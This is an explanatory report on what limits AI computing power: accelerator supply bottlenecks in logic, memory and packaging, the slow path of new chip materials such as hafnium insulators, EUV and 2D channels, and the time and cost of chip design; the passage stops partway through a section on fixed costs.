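# Materials, cost and time from chip discovery to mass production as a limit on AI computing power

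## What must be made before AI gains computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity available to train and run AI models. The industry measures it in operations, chips or gigawatts of data centre capacity. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chip packages built for AI calculations, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Demand for accelerators is growing fast. NVIDIA's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier.

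AI accelerators depend on a long supply chain, and most of its stages are slow and expensive to expand. The chain starts with purified silicon and other materials, continues through chip design, fabrication, memory and packaging, and ends in a data centre with electricity and cooling. Its pace affects how quickly AI can spread, and therefore how much AI substitutes for paid human labour.

### From silicon to data centre

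NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, or B300, is a convenient example for tracing the supply chain of an AI accelerator. It made up 63% of NVIDIA's unit sales by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to the research group's dataset on AI chip components. NVIDIA lists two dies (pieces of silicon that each carry one circuit) with a total of 208 billion transistors (microscopic switches), eight stacks of memory that hold 288 gigabytes in total, and a power draw of up to 1,400 watts. Systems with its successor, Rubin, had begun to ship by November 2026. Rubin also has two dies and 288 gigabytes of memory, but it has 336 billion transistors and uses a newer kind of memory.

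The raw material is silicon dioxide. Manufacturers purify it, melt it, grow it into a single cylindrical crystal and slice the crystal into wafers, the discs on which factories make circuits. They then polish each wafer until its surface defects measure fractions of an atom, as Arena's *Teaching Sand to Think* describes. Later steps add boron and phosphorus, which change where current can flow in the silicon, and films a few atoms thick, which become wires and insulation. Chemical companies supply many of these materials, and manufacturers put each new one through qualification, the tests a material, supplier or chip must pass before volume use. Ganesh Panaman, an executive in the electronics business of Germany's Merck KGaA, writes that discoveries now come at an unprecedented pace but that scaling them up remains difficult and slow.

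A material is useful only as part of a manufacturing process, the long series of steps that a factory repeats on every wafer. Each generation of process is called a node and has a name containing a number of nanometres, which once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) states that the number is now a marketing label and no longer measures anything physical. Blackwell Ultra uses 4NP, a process in the 5 nm family of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. TSMC accounted for about 90% of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024.

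NVIDIA designs chips and pays other companies to make them. It is called "fabless" because it owns no fab, a factory that makes chips on wafers. Google designs its TPUs with the American firm Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops Trainium chips with help from outside partners. Large teams design chips with specialised software, and the design stage ends with tape-out, when the finished design is handed to the factory.

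After tape-out, the factory or a specialist supplier makes the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. A lithography machine uses light to copy each pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. These machines can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of a die. Blackwell Ultra has two dies because each already fills that area.

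In the fab, the wafer goes through repeated cycles of depositing material, printing, etching and altering the silicon. A leading-edge chip takes thousands of steps and can have as many as a hundred layers. Workers then test the wafer and cut out the dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. Epoch AI puts it at 50–85% for advanced nodes, with large dies at the lower end because they are more likely to contain a defect. A new process or product usually starts with poor yield and small volume, and the ramp is the increase from there to full output.

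Memory and processors require such different manufacturing processes that they cannot share a piece of silicon, so memory comes from other companies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs. They stack thin memory dies and run wires vertically through the stack. A Blackwell Ultra accelerator has eight stacks of twelve dies, or 96 memory dies, beside the two logic dies that do the calculations. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, memory accounted for 63% of what the four largest American designers of AI chips spent on components, and logic for 13%.

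Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one package. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects the package to the circuit board. A packaging failure is costly because it also wastes the good logic dies and memory in the package. In Epoch AI's model, logic wafers leave the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging starts about eight weeks before. An Epoch AI analysis of supply constraints puts logic die production sixteen weeks before shipment, so the interval is uncertain by more than a month.

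A finished accelerator adds no computing power until it is installed. NVIDIA's large systems put 72 accelerators in one rack. According to the Stanford University review, such a rack with the slightly older B200 chips produces 120 kilowatts of heat, about 120 times the average power use of an American household. Air cannot carry that much heat away, so the racks need liquid cooling. At 120 kilowatts a rack, one gigawatt can run about 600,000 accelerators, or fewer after accounting for the power used by the building's cooling system. Forecasters can use this ratio to convert between chips and gigawatts.

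### The cost slope

Each stage between a laboratory result and volume production costs more and takes longer than the one before, but the cost per chip falls once volume is high. "Cost slope" is a name for this pattern, though not a standard technical term.

Costs rise steeply between discovery and mass production. A laboratory can try out a new material on a handful of samples, but developing a chip can cost more than $100 million and take over two years, according to the Stanford review. TSMC is spending $65 billion on its first three fabs in Arizona, or more than $20 billion each, Focus Taiwan reports. One company seldom funds every stage itself. NVIDIA, for example, pays for chip design directly but for the fab only through the price of wafers.

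Cost per chip falls for two reasons. First, fixed spending spreads over more units. A design that cost $100 million adds $10,000 to each chip if the company sells 10,000 of them, and $100 if it sells a million. For comparison, Epoch estimates that all the components of an H200, an older NVIDIA accelerator, cost $3,480. Second, yield, the share of dies that work, rises. Epoch's model uses a price of about $17,500 for a wafer in the 5 nm family. If such a wafer holds 60 large dies, each good die costs $583 at a yield of 50% and $343 at 85%.

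The slope also explains why supply trails demand. A manufacturer must commit most of the money before it knows whether the customers will still be there, so a careful one builds less than its most optimistic customers ask for. The lead time, the interval between committing money to new capacity and getting usable output from it, is years for a fab. C.C. Wei, who heads TSMC, told investors he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real because the company had to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

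### Why one scarce part sets the total

A Blackwell Ultra takes two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one place on a packaging line. A ninth stack has nowhere to go, and no number of spare logic dies makes up for a missing stack. Economists say that such inputs combine in fixed proportions. The number of accelerators that suppliers can complete in a given period is then:

output = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per accelerator), (packaging supply ÷ packaging per accelerator) and (memory supply ÷ memory per accelerator)

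Suppose that in one year there is enough logic for 12 million accelerators, enough packaging for 10 million and enough memory for 8 million. Output is 8 million because memory is the bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits total output. More logic would only leave more dies unused. More memory would raise output, but only to 10 million, where packaging becomes the bottleneck. A forecast based only on logic capacity would overestimate that year's output by half.

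Estimates of the components needed per accelerator must include waste. Epoch's formulas calculate the components used to make a given number of chips by dividing by the yield at each step. In reverse, they give the number of chips that a supply of components allows. If 5% of packages fail, each Blackwell Ultra that ships uses up 303 gigabytes of memory rather than the 288 it contains. For logic, the earlier wafer with 60 dies, now at a yield of 70%, provides 42 good dies. These are enough for 21 accelerators, of which about 20 survive packaging, so 12 million accelerators require about 600,000 logic wafers. A higher yield raises output without new machines, but only if the improvement is at the bottleneck.

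Chips can sit half-finished while they wait for other parts. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes Blackwell chips that NVIDIA held in the autumn of 2025 that had finished logic but still needed packaging. Some unfinished stock is normal because packaging comes after the logic is made, but the stock grows when logic keeps arriving and another part does not.

Each chip design needs its components in fixed proportions, but designers can change those proportions in the next design. If the accelerators in the example needed half as much memory each, the same memory supply would be enough for 16 million, but packaging would limit output to 10 million. Whether this helps depends on the work, because a model that no longer fits in one accelerator's memory has to be spread over several. In practice, designers have increased the memory per accelerator, from 141 gigabytes in the H200 to 288 in the B300. Epoch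 AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives such differences between designs as the reason to track components, since it is impossible to tell from a count of finished chips which part is scarce.

### Shortages that money relieves and shortages that need time

Some shortages end within months if a buyer pays enough, because the capacity exists and somebody else is using it. This was true of logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity that year. Much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking chips. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic a softer constraint because AI companies could outbid the other customers instead of waiting for new factories. Outbidding creates no new capacity, so phone makers get fewer wafers, the price goes up for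 everyone, and the method stops working as AI's share of the total grows.

The same four companies took about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so they could gain little more memory or packaging by outbidding other buyers. These shares do not prove a shortage, but they do mean that further growth has to come from new production lines. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines and even for the EUV machines in them. Such offers can start construction earlier, but the lines still take time to build, equip and ramp up. TSMC is in a similar position once its existing fabs are full. TrendForce reports that Wei expects the company's 2026 spending to add little to output in 2026 and only marginally more in 2027, so for the near term TSMC is trying to get more wafers out of the fabs it has.

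### New chips and installed chips

The minimum rule gives the number of new accelerators made in a year, but AI companies compute with the whole stock of accelerators that are installed and running. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the new chips that operators install, minus those they retire. For example, if operators start with 20 million accelerators, install 8 million and retire 2 million, the stock grows to 26 million. If the factories had made 12 million new chips instead, 50% more, the stock would have reached 30 million, only 15% more. One good or bad year in the factories therefore has a limited effect on total compute.

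Counting chips understates the growth in computing power, because new chips are faster. In FP8, a common number format, a Blackwell Ultra performs five quadrillion operations a second, compared with two quadrillion for a chip from the previous generation, Hopper. If the 20 million old accelerators were all Hoppers and the 8 million new ones all Blackwell Ultras, the number of chips would rise by 40% and their combined computing power would double.

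Not every new chip is put to use right away. According to a Reuters report that Epoch cites, NVIDIA had around 700,000 H200s in its inventory at the end of 2025, which had used up logic, memory and packaging but were not running any computations. Epoch thinks the company probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the United States approved the exports.

Every task an AI does takes time on an accelerator chip, and how much time depends on the efficiency of the software. At a given efficiency, chip production limits how much work AI can take over. The price of chips also limits it, because an employer gains from switching to AI only where it costs less than the people who do the job now.

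## Taking a new material from the laboratory to the production line

For decades, chips improved mainly because manufacturers made transistors smaller and therefore cheaper. Shrinking transistors now helps less. The cost per transistor levelled off around 2012, according to the Stanford University review, and further gains will have to come from design, materials and better ways of joining chips together.

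Suresh Rajaraman, who runs the thin films business at EMD Electronics, told a panel at the CES 2026 trade show that a new material can take a decade or more to go from laboratory discovery to high-volume manufacturing. According to McKinsey's account of the panel, he also said it has "sometimes" taken ten years, so the figure describes slow cases, not the average. EMD Electronics supplies materials to chipmakers and presents AI as its way to develop them faster, so it has a reason to stress how slow the usual process is. Still, two well-documented changes took even longer, about 12 years for hafnium-based insulators and 33 for EUV lithography.

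### The stages and what goes wrong in them

In a transistor, the voltage on a gate turns the current through a channel on or off. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. Today's chips use silicon for the channel, and the leading candidates to replace it are two-dimensional (2D) materials, crystals one or a few atoms thick. The Belgian research centre imec has put several of them through its pilot line, a small factory that uses the same tools and 300 mm wafers as a commercial fab. Schram, Smets and colleagues (2026) describe the results, including the failures, in unusual detail in *Integration and electrical evaluation of WS2 and MoS2 fets*.

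Development begins when researchers peel a flake from a crystal or grow a small film and measure a property, such as how easily electrons move through it. They drop the material if the property is too weak or if the material is unstable next to silicon. Failure at this stage wastes little more than the researchers' time.

The next step is a working device, usually one transistor. The material needs metal contacts and an insulator, and either can spoil it. Manufacturers normally tune silicon by firing ions of other elements into it. According to imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap*, replacing even one atom matters much more in a 2D material, and the same treatment badly degrades the flow of current. One good transistor is also limited evidence, because researchers can make many and publish the best. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of 2D electronics, calls such a transistor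 a "hero device" and describes moving to whole circuits with good yield as a key task for the coming years.

A factory needs a material to be uniform across the whole wafer. When researchers stack 2D films, dirt trapped between the layers gathers into small bubbles. The clean areas between the bubbles are only micrometres wide, which is enough for a prototype but not for a dense circuit. *The 2D Materials Roadmap* (2025) reports that every assembly method still had this kind of unevenness after 12 years of intensive work.

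Engineers measure uniformity by comparing the voltages at which neighbouring transistors switch. The differences grow as transistors shrink, because there is less area over which small flaws can average out:

spread in switching voltage ≈ A ÷ √(gate area)

A is a constant for each manufacturing process, and a lower value is better. Schram and colleagues measured 18 millivolt-micrometres for their top-gated 2D transistors and cite 0.86 for TSMC's 3 nm silicon process. For a gate of 100 by 100 nanometres, the formula gives a spread of about 180 millivolts for the 2D transistors and 9 millivolts for the silicon ones. Processors run on roughly one volt or less, so 180 millivolts is a serious spread. Transistors also varied more between the pilot line's wafers than within a single wafer, and the engineers have not found the main cause.

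The material must also survive all the other steps in the process, and the heat used to grow it must not damage circuits already on the wafer. imec grows its tungsten disulfide film at 950 °C, but *LAB-to-FAB Transition of 2D FETs* gives a limit of about 450 °C for a wafer that already carries circuits. One solution is to grow the film on a separate wafer and then transfer it using an adhesive and a glass carrier. Intel has instead found chemicals that let it grow films directly at 300–400 °C.

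Other steps damaged imec's films mechanically. A 2D film sticks only weakly to the surface below, and when the engineers deposited a standard silicon dioxide mask on top, the film peeled off. A softer mask solved that problem, but patches 100 micrometres or more on a side still came loose in later steps, while patches of 10 micrometres or less stayed attached. In one early version, etching for the metal contacts cut a few nanometres too deep into the insulator, and none of the transistors worked. University laboratories often loosen films with potassium or sodium hydroxide, but imec's line does not allow these chemicals, so the engineers had to use warm water instead.

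Some problems appear only in the factory. Small molybdenum disulfide transistors that imec made in its pilot line did not turn off within the measurable voltage range, while laboratory transistors made from the same transferred material did. The engineers suspect that hydrogen enters the material during processing. A failure at this stage costs more than a failed laboratory sample because changing one step can disrupt several others, and engineers must run new wafers through the whole sequence to check.

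Reliability tests check whether a working device will keep working. imec's engineers held a voltage on the gate for up to 1,000 seconds and measured how far the switching point drifted as charge became stuck in the insulator. The drift was worse than in other 2D prototypes and far from the standard that silicon meets. They also stored finished wafers and measured them again later. One batch had not changed after 17 months, but another had partly lost its ability to switch after eight, for reasons the engineers do not yet understand. Faults like this take months to appear, and by then other teams may have built on the same recipe.

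Materials companies must then deliver the same substance in volume, with contamination controlled to parts per trillion or better. The best films can be the hardest to scale. For example, imec's highest-quality molybdenum disulfide grows on two-inch sapphire wafers, and a 300 mm wafer has about 35 times the area. A supplier that builds a plant for a new material may have no other customer for it if the chipmaker drops the material.

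Finally, the chipmaker qualifies the material on its own production line, comparing yield, reliability and cost with the existing process. Even a material already in use has to be qualified again when it comes from a new supplier. A material can pass every technical test and still be rejected because it is late or too expensive. By then the chipmaker may have planned a generation of products around it.

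Suppose, as an invented example, that the first of these seven stages costs $1 million and each later stage costs three times as much as the one before. The full path then costs about $1.1 billion, two-thirds of it for qualification, the last stage. A candidate that fails at the end wastes that entire sum, compared with $1 million for one that fails its first measurement. If 30% of the candidates entering each stage fail there, about 8% reach production.

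### Hafnium insulators took about twelve years

Silicon dioxide insulated the gates of transistors from the 1960s. Manufacturers thinned it with each generation, and by 2003 it was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms. At that thickness electrons can pass through it, an effect called quantum tunnelling. This leakage wasted power and produced heat, and it had grown about a hundredfold in two years.

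The gate controls the channel through an electric field. A better insulator therefore has to be thick enough to stop electrons but still let the field act on the channel. The dielectric constant, k, measures how strongly a material concentrates an electric field, and engineers use it to compare insulators:

equivalent thickness = actual thickness × (k of silicon dioxide ÷ k of the new material)

Silicon dioxide has a k of about 4 and hafnium dioxide about 21, so a three-nanometre layer of hafnium dioxide has the same electrical effect as a 0.6-nanometre layer of silicon dioxide. The thicker layer is much harder for electrons to cross.

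Intel and other chipmakers began to look for a replacement in the mid-1990s. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), an account from inside Intel, describes how the team tested oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum in simple capacitors. For two years all of them performed badly, because both of Intel's deposition methods left the films with tiny gaps that trapped charge. Hafnium and zirconium films worked much better once the team switched to atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. No chipmaker had yet used that method to make processors.

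The first transistors with the new insulators performed worse than the old ones because they needed too much voltage to switch on and charge moved through them slowly. Experiments and computer simulations traced both problems to the silicon gate above the insulator and suggested that a metal gate would fix them. Intel then had to find two metals, one for a processor's n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, and one for its p-type transistors, in which positive charges carry it.

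In mid-2003 Intel built transistors that worked well with both the hafnium insulator and metal gates. It used an older 130 nm process and had not yet put the two types of transistor on the same wafer. By late 2004, development for the 45 nm generation had produced enough evidence for Intel to commit to the new materials. A memory test chip with more than a billion transistors worked in January 2006, the first processors followed in January 2007, and volume production began later that year. Research had taken about eight years and development another four.

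By 2003 Intel's rivals had also settled on hafnium, so the choice of material gave Intel little advantage. In 2005 the industry consortium SEMATECH announced a hafnium silicate insulator with a metal gate, with which electrons moved at 90% of the speed they reach with silicon dioxide. *Engineers Achieve Breakthroughs Enabling Implementation of High-k Dielectrics at 45 nm* (2005) describes this as the end of a lengthy effort. Fitting the metal into the manufacturing process was harder. Manufacturers normally made the gate first and then heated the wafer to repair the silicon, but few suitable metals could withstand the heat. Intel added the metal after heating, which many of its competitors thought too difficult. The new gate cut leakage through the insulator by more than a factor of ten.

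### EUV lithography took 33 years

EUV is a way of printing circuits rather than a material, but it went through similar stages and needed new mirrors, masks and light-sensitive coatings. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT presented the first EUV images, with a resolution of 4 micrometres, in 1986 to an audience that largely doubted him. By 1990 researchers at AT&T had printed details of 50 nanometres, according to *EUV Lithography* (Naulleau, 2019). Researchers had shown within four years that the principle worked, but volume production did not begin for another 29 years.

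ASML started its own EUV programme in 1997. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), the company's history of the project, gives the main dates. Two research centres received prototypes in 2006, and one of them made the first full-size test chips in 2008. Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010. The first product with EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019.

Much of the delay after 2010 came from the light source. It makes EUV light by firing a laser twice at each of 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Early sources were too dim, so each wafer needed a longer exposure, and the machine printed fewer wafers an hour at a higher cost per wafer. EUV became affordable once the source reached 250 watts, enough for about 125 wafers an hour. Chipmakers also needed one or two generations of their own processes to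 adapt masks, coatings and design software. Intel, Samsung and TSMC thought the technology important enough to help pay for ASML's research from 2012, in return for shares.

Jos Benschop, who launched ASML's programme, predicted that volume production would start in 2006. He later admitted that his prediction was 13 years too early.

Hafnium and EUV both succeeded, so their histories leave out the candidates that took just as long but never reached production. One of EUV's rivals printed with soft X-rays through a mask held just above the wafer. According to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*, researchers worked on it from the early 1980s and gave up around 2000.

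### Two-dimensional channels in 2026

Silicon channels leak current when they become very short. Thinner channels are easier to switch off, which is the main attraction of 2D materials. imec first put a 2D material on a 300 mm wafer in 2017, and nine years later the work is still at the pilot stage.

The most important recent result came in June 2026, when imec worked with ASML and TSMC to build n-type and p-type 2D transistors on the same 300 mm wafer (imec, 2026). The channels were as short as 28 nanometres, and the spacing between gates was 50 nanometres, close to that of today's most advanced chips. The p-type transistors, long the weaker type, performed almost as well as the best from any laboratory. Overall, 94% of the transistors worked.

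Having 94% of transistors work is good for research but far too low for a product. If failures are independent, the chance that a circuit of 100 such transistors has no faulty one is 0.94 to the power of 100, or 0.2%. Each of the two dies in a Blackwell Ultra has 104 billion transistors. For half of such dies to be free of faults, no more than about one transistor in 150 billion could fail. Designers can add spare circuits to tolerate some faults, but these cannot make up for a 6% failure rate. Silicon is already in the required range. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025) reports that NVIDIA, at a conference in December 2024, put the defect rate at below one per trillion electrical connections.

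Koch and Patel saw growing the film as the fundamental problem. Most researchers grow it elsewhere and transfer it to the wafer, which Koch and Patel regarded as a laboratory technique that would not scale to high volume. But imec tested transfers between whole 300 mm wafers as early as 2020 and significantly improved their yield in 2024, which weakens this objection. Its June 2026 transistors still depended on a transfer, and a fab would have to make such transfers quickly and almost perfectly on thousands of wafers a week.

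*TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the three partners now aim for mass production within five years and are developing the equipment in southern Taiwan. That would mean 2031 at the latest. Intel needed four years to get from its first good hafnium transistors to volume production, so five years is possible, but Intel changed only the gate and its insulator and kept the silicon channel. The EUV forecasts are another reason for caution about dates set by the companies developing a technology. Even if the partners meet their target, 2D channels will add nothing to the supply of AI chips before the end of the decade.

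### Why refinement usually wins

At every stage, a chipmaker can drop the new material and improve the old one instead. While a new material is still in the laboratory, silicon transistors keep improving. Engineers long believed that silicon gates shorter than about 10 nanometres would leak too much, which was a main argument for 2D channels. Then Intel showed a silicon transistor with a 6-nanometre gate that performed well. Koch and Patel concluded that this probably delays 2D materials further, since chipmakers avoid the risk of a complex new technology while they have an alternative.

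In the pilot line, a refinement can reuse almost all of the existing steps, and engineers know how those steps behave. They don't know how the steps will behave with a new material. TSMC found that a routine wet-chemical step, harmless to silicon, shifted the switching voltage of 2D transistors it had already made. For reliability testing, engineers have decades of data on silicon, which they lack for a new material. At qualification, the main issue is time, because customers now expect a new AI chip every year and a late material would delay all the products that need it.

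Whether a company should refine its existing material or switch to a new one depends on the risk of delay. Suppose refinement is certain to improve performance by 10%. A new material would improve it by 25% if it is ready on time, but if it is late, the delay would hurt the company as much as a 30% loss of performance. If the probability of being on time is p, the expected gain from the new material is 25p − 30(1 − p), which exceeds 10 only if p is above about 73%. If the old material can't be improved further, the new one is worth trying when p is above about 55%. These numbers are made up, but the same reasoning explains why new materials seldom enter production until the old ones can no longer be improved.

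Hafnium fits this pattern. Intel kept its silicon dioxide insulator 1.2 nanometres thick from the 90 nm generation to the 65 nm generation, while designers found other ways to save power. When Intel changed the insulator, it limited the number of other changes. *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors*, a technical presentation by Mistry, Allen and colleagues, lists "193nm dry patterning", an established printing method, among the features of the new process. Semiconductor Digest reported that engineers who took apart one of the finished processors found that about 1.1 nanometres of silicon dioxide remained under the hafnium layer.

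### How much time AI can save

AI has made it much faster to propose new materials. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. In the same month, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders while software plans the experiments and interprets the results. The laboratory reported making 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

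Chemists soon disputed how new these materials were. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found scant evidence among GNoME's predictions of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In their view, about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed that the atoms were ordered.

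Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted structures. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better, but said the purpose had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. His reply answers part of the criticism, since the A-Lab did carry out syntheses quickly without people, but its software was not good enough at identifying what it had made.

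Later work has measured the speed of synthesis more directly. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes an automated laboratory that varies the ingredients continuously and takes measurements as the mixture flows past, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems of its kind. The team tested it on quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals made in liquid. Trials of a film on a 300 mm wafer are harder to speed up because each one can involve weeks of other processing.

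Little evidence is available on scale-up and qualification beyond what companies say. EMD Electronics uses AI to search for molecules, predict how materials will behave in a real fab and find patterns in anonymised manufacturing data. These are the right places to look for time savings, since the later stages take years, but Rajaraman gave no figure for the time saved.

The history of hafnium gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save. Finding candidates faster would have helped little, because Intel had a usable list from the start. Better predictions of how materials behave together could have helped a lot. Intel spent two years on films that failed because of how it deposited them, and simulations helped to identify the metal gate as the solution. If AI had halved the eight years of research and left the four years of development unchanged, the process would have taken eight years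 instead of twelve. On that timetable, a material that AI proposes in 2027 would reach volume production in about 2035. To bring that date much closer, AI would also have to shorten the work on test wafers, reliability and yield.

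## Designing a chip and reaching a good yield

Most new accelerators use a manufacturing process that already exists, so their designers do not have to wait a decade for a new material. A new chip still takes about two to three years from plan to volume production, and its designers have to guess which AI models it will run. Reiner Pope, a former architect of Google's TPUs who now heads the chip start-up MatX, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in early 2026 that models change much faster than chips. Even an AI company that designs its own chips has to plan for a range of models it might use two years later.

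### From plan to tape-out

Architects first decide how to divide the chip between calculation, memory and the connections between them. They write a small simulator for that design and test ideas on it before anyone describes a circuit in detail. In an AI chip, this stage largely fixes the peak speed, which is the number of multiplications per clock cycle times the cycles per second. For example, a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 multipliers at one gigahertz performs a quadrillion multiplications a second. Companies now also have to tell suppliers early on how many wafers, memory stacks and packages they expect to need, as Wong, Patel and Kundojjala point out in *The EDA Primer* (2026).

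Logic designers then describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, which resembles ordinary program code. In most large chips only 20–30% of this code is new. The rest comes from earlier products or from companies that license ready-made blocks.

Verification engineers look for errors by simulating the circuit with millions of random inputs and comparing the results with a reference model. For critical blocks, they can also prove mathematically that a given error cannot occur. Most tests finish quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks because engineers have to write them for rare combinations of events. Pope estimates that logic design and verification together take 9 to 15 months. Verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort, according to Wong and colleagues. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, found that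 it takes about half of a project's time.

In physical layout, software turns the code into logic gates, places each gate on the die and connects them with up to 19 layers of metal wiring. Engineers check the result against the factory's design rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. If a signal arrives too late, they may have to change the logic.

These steps overlap. Engineers can start laying out one block while others are still verifying another, but at some point the team has to stop adding functions. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the typical time from writing the code to testing the first chips at about 18 months. Manufacturing takes four or five of those months, which leaves 13 or 14 for logic design, verification and layout.

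Chip design can start before the manufacturing process is ready. Chipmakers give their closest customers a provisional description of a new process, based at first on simulation, and refine it using results from test wafers. Customers had an early description of Intel's 18A process by September 2022. Intel released the final version in July 2024 and launched its first 18A processors in January 2026.

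### What has to wait for silicon

MatX expects to receive its first chips four or five months after tape-out, including the time to make the masks. Wong and colleagues give 8–12 weeks for the first wafers in one passage and three to four months for fabrication in another. Customers can save several weeks by paying for priority in the fab.

Software teams can start work before the chip is made by loading its design onto an emulator. This is a large array of reprogrammable chips that behaves like the finished product but runs at only about 50 megahertz. That is roughly 1,000 times faster than simulation and fast enough to start an operating system. Some faults appear only in real silicon, where engineers can measure heat, voltage and signal quality at full speed.

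If the first chips have a serious fault, the company has to correct the design and send it back to the factory, which engineers call a re-spin. Sometimes changing the metal wiring is enough, and Pope says the new masks then cost only about $100,000. If the fault is deeper, the company has to pay for the whole tape-out again. Even the cheaper correction takes time because the factory has to process new wafers, and Wong and colleagues say a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars in the AI market.

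Estimates of how often the first version of a chip is good enough for production vary widely. Pope says that about half of first tape-outs are. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, 5% of respondents working on chips other than reprogrammable ones reported success with the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives 24% for the survey before 2024's and about 30% as the historical level. In 2024, Siemens changed how it recruits participants, so the older figures are less comparable. It also sells verification software, and its 2026 sample includes many teams that design processors and AI accelerators. But Wong and colleagues also write that first versions rarely go into production, so a realistic schedule for a new accelerator includes at least one re-spin.

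Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* describes an especially pronounced decline in first-silicon success among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including operators of large data centres.

Qualification of the finished chip includes running it hot to find early failures, usually for 72 to 168 hours but for up to 1,000 hours for chips used in cars and aircraft. Meanwhile, customers test sample chips in their own systems, and then production ramps up. To launch a new accelerator every year, companies work on several designs at once. Pope describes a common pattern in which a company adopts a new process and new memory in one year and a new architecture in the next.

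### What a design costs

The best-known estimates of design costs come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). IBS estimates that a 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, as Shilov reports in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The remaining amount, about $257 million, covers work such as architecture, layout and prototypes.

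VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022) also gives figures for older nodes. VBsemi sells electronic components and took the numbers from a presentation by the chip company Marvell, so it is a weak source. Its 2 nm figure is almost the same as the IBS one, which suggests the whole series comes from IBS.

Many engineers think these figures are too high. IBS assumes that a company develops a fairly large chip without reusing existing designs or using AI design tools. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes the IBS numbers as maximum costs. IBS has also lowered its estimates as nodes matured. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* compares IBS charts from 2014 and 2018 and finds that the figure for 16 nm fell by about two-thirds. A similar reduction would bring the estimate for a 5 nm chip to around $280 million.

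Actual spending by start-ups is lower still. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) reports that several start-ups had made 7 nm chips for $50–75 million each, including software, design and tape-out.

| Node | Series from VBsemi | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $43 million | IBS: $85 million in 2014, $51 million in 2018 |
| 16 nm | not given | IBS: $310 million in 2014, $106 million in 2018 |
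| 7 nm | $249 million | SemiAnalysis: $50–75 million for start-ups |
| 5 nm | $449 million | IBS: $542 million in 2018 |
| 3 nm | $581 million | not given |
| 2 nm | $724 million | IBS: $725 million |

The high and low figures measure different things. IBS estimates the cost of creating everything a large chip needs, while a start-up buys or licenses most of it. Established companies reuse their work too, but they can spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on an architecture that they use in a family of chips. Semiconductor Engineering concludes that no real chip has cost as much as the published figures, but that the figures are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

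MatX's figures fit the lower end. Pope puts a first tape-out at $30 million and the cost of producing a chip in small volumes at roughly $100 million. In a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared the $30 million with $10,000 for a first reprogrammable chip. Masks account for much of the tape-out cost. A full set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 90 nm and more than $10 million at 7 nm, and SemiAnalysis expected about $40 million at 3 nm. The $100 million does not cover volume production. MatX raised another $500 million to expand its manufacturing and supply chain.

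### How fixed costs decide who can enter

A $500 million design adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 50,000 of them, but only $500 if it makes a million.

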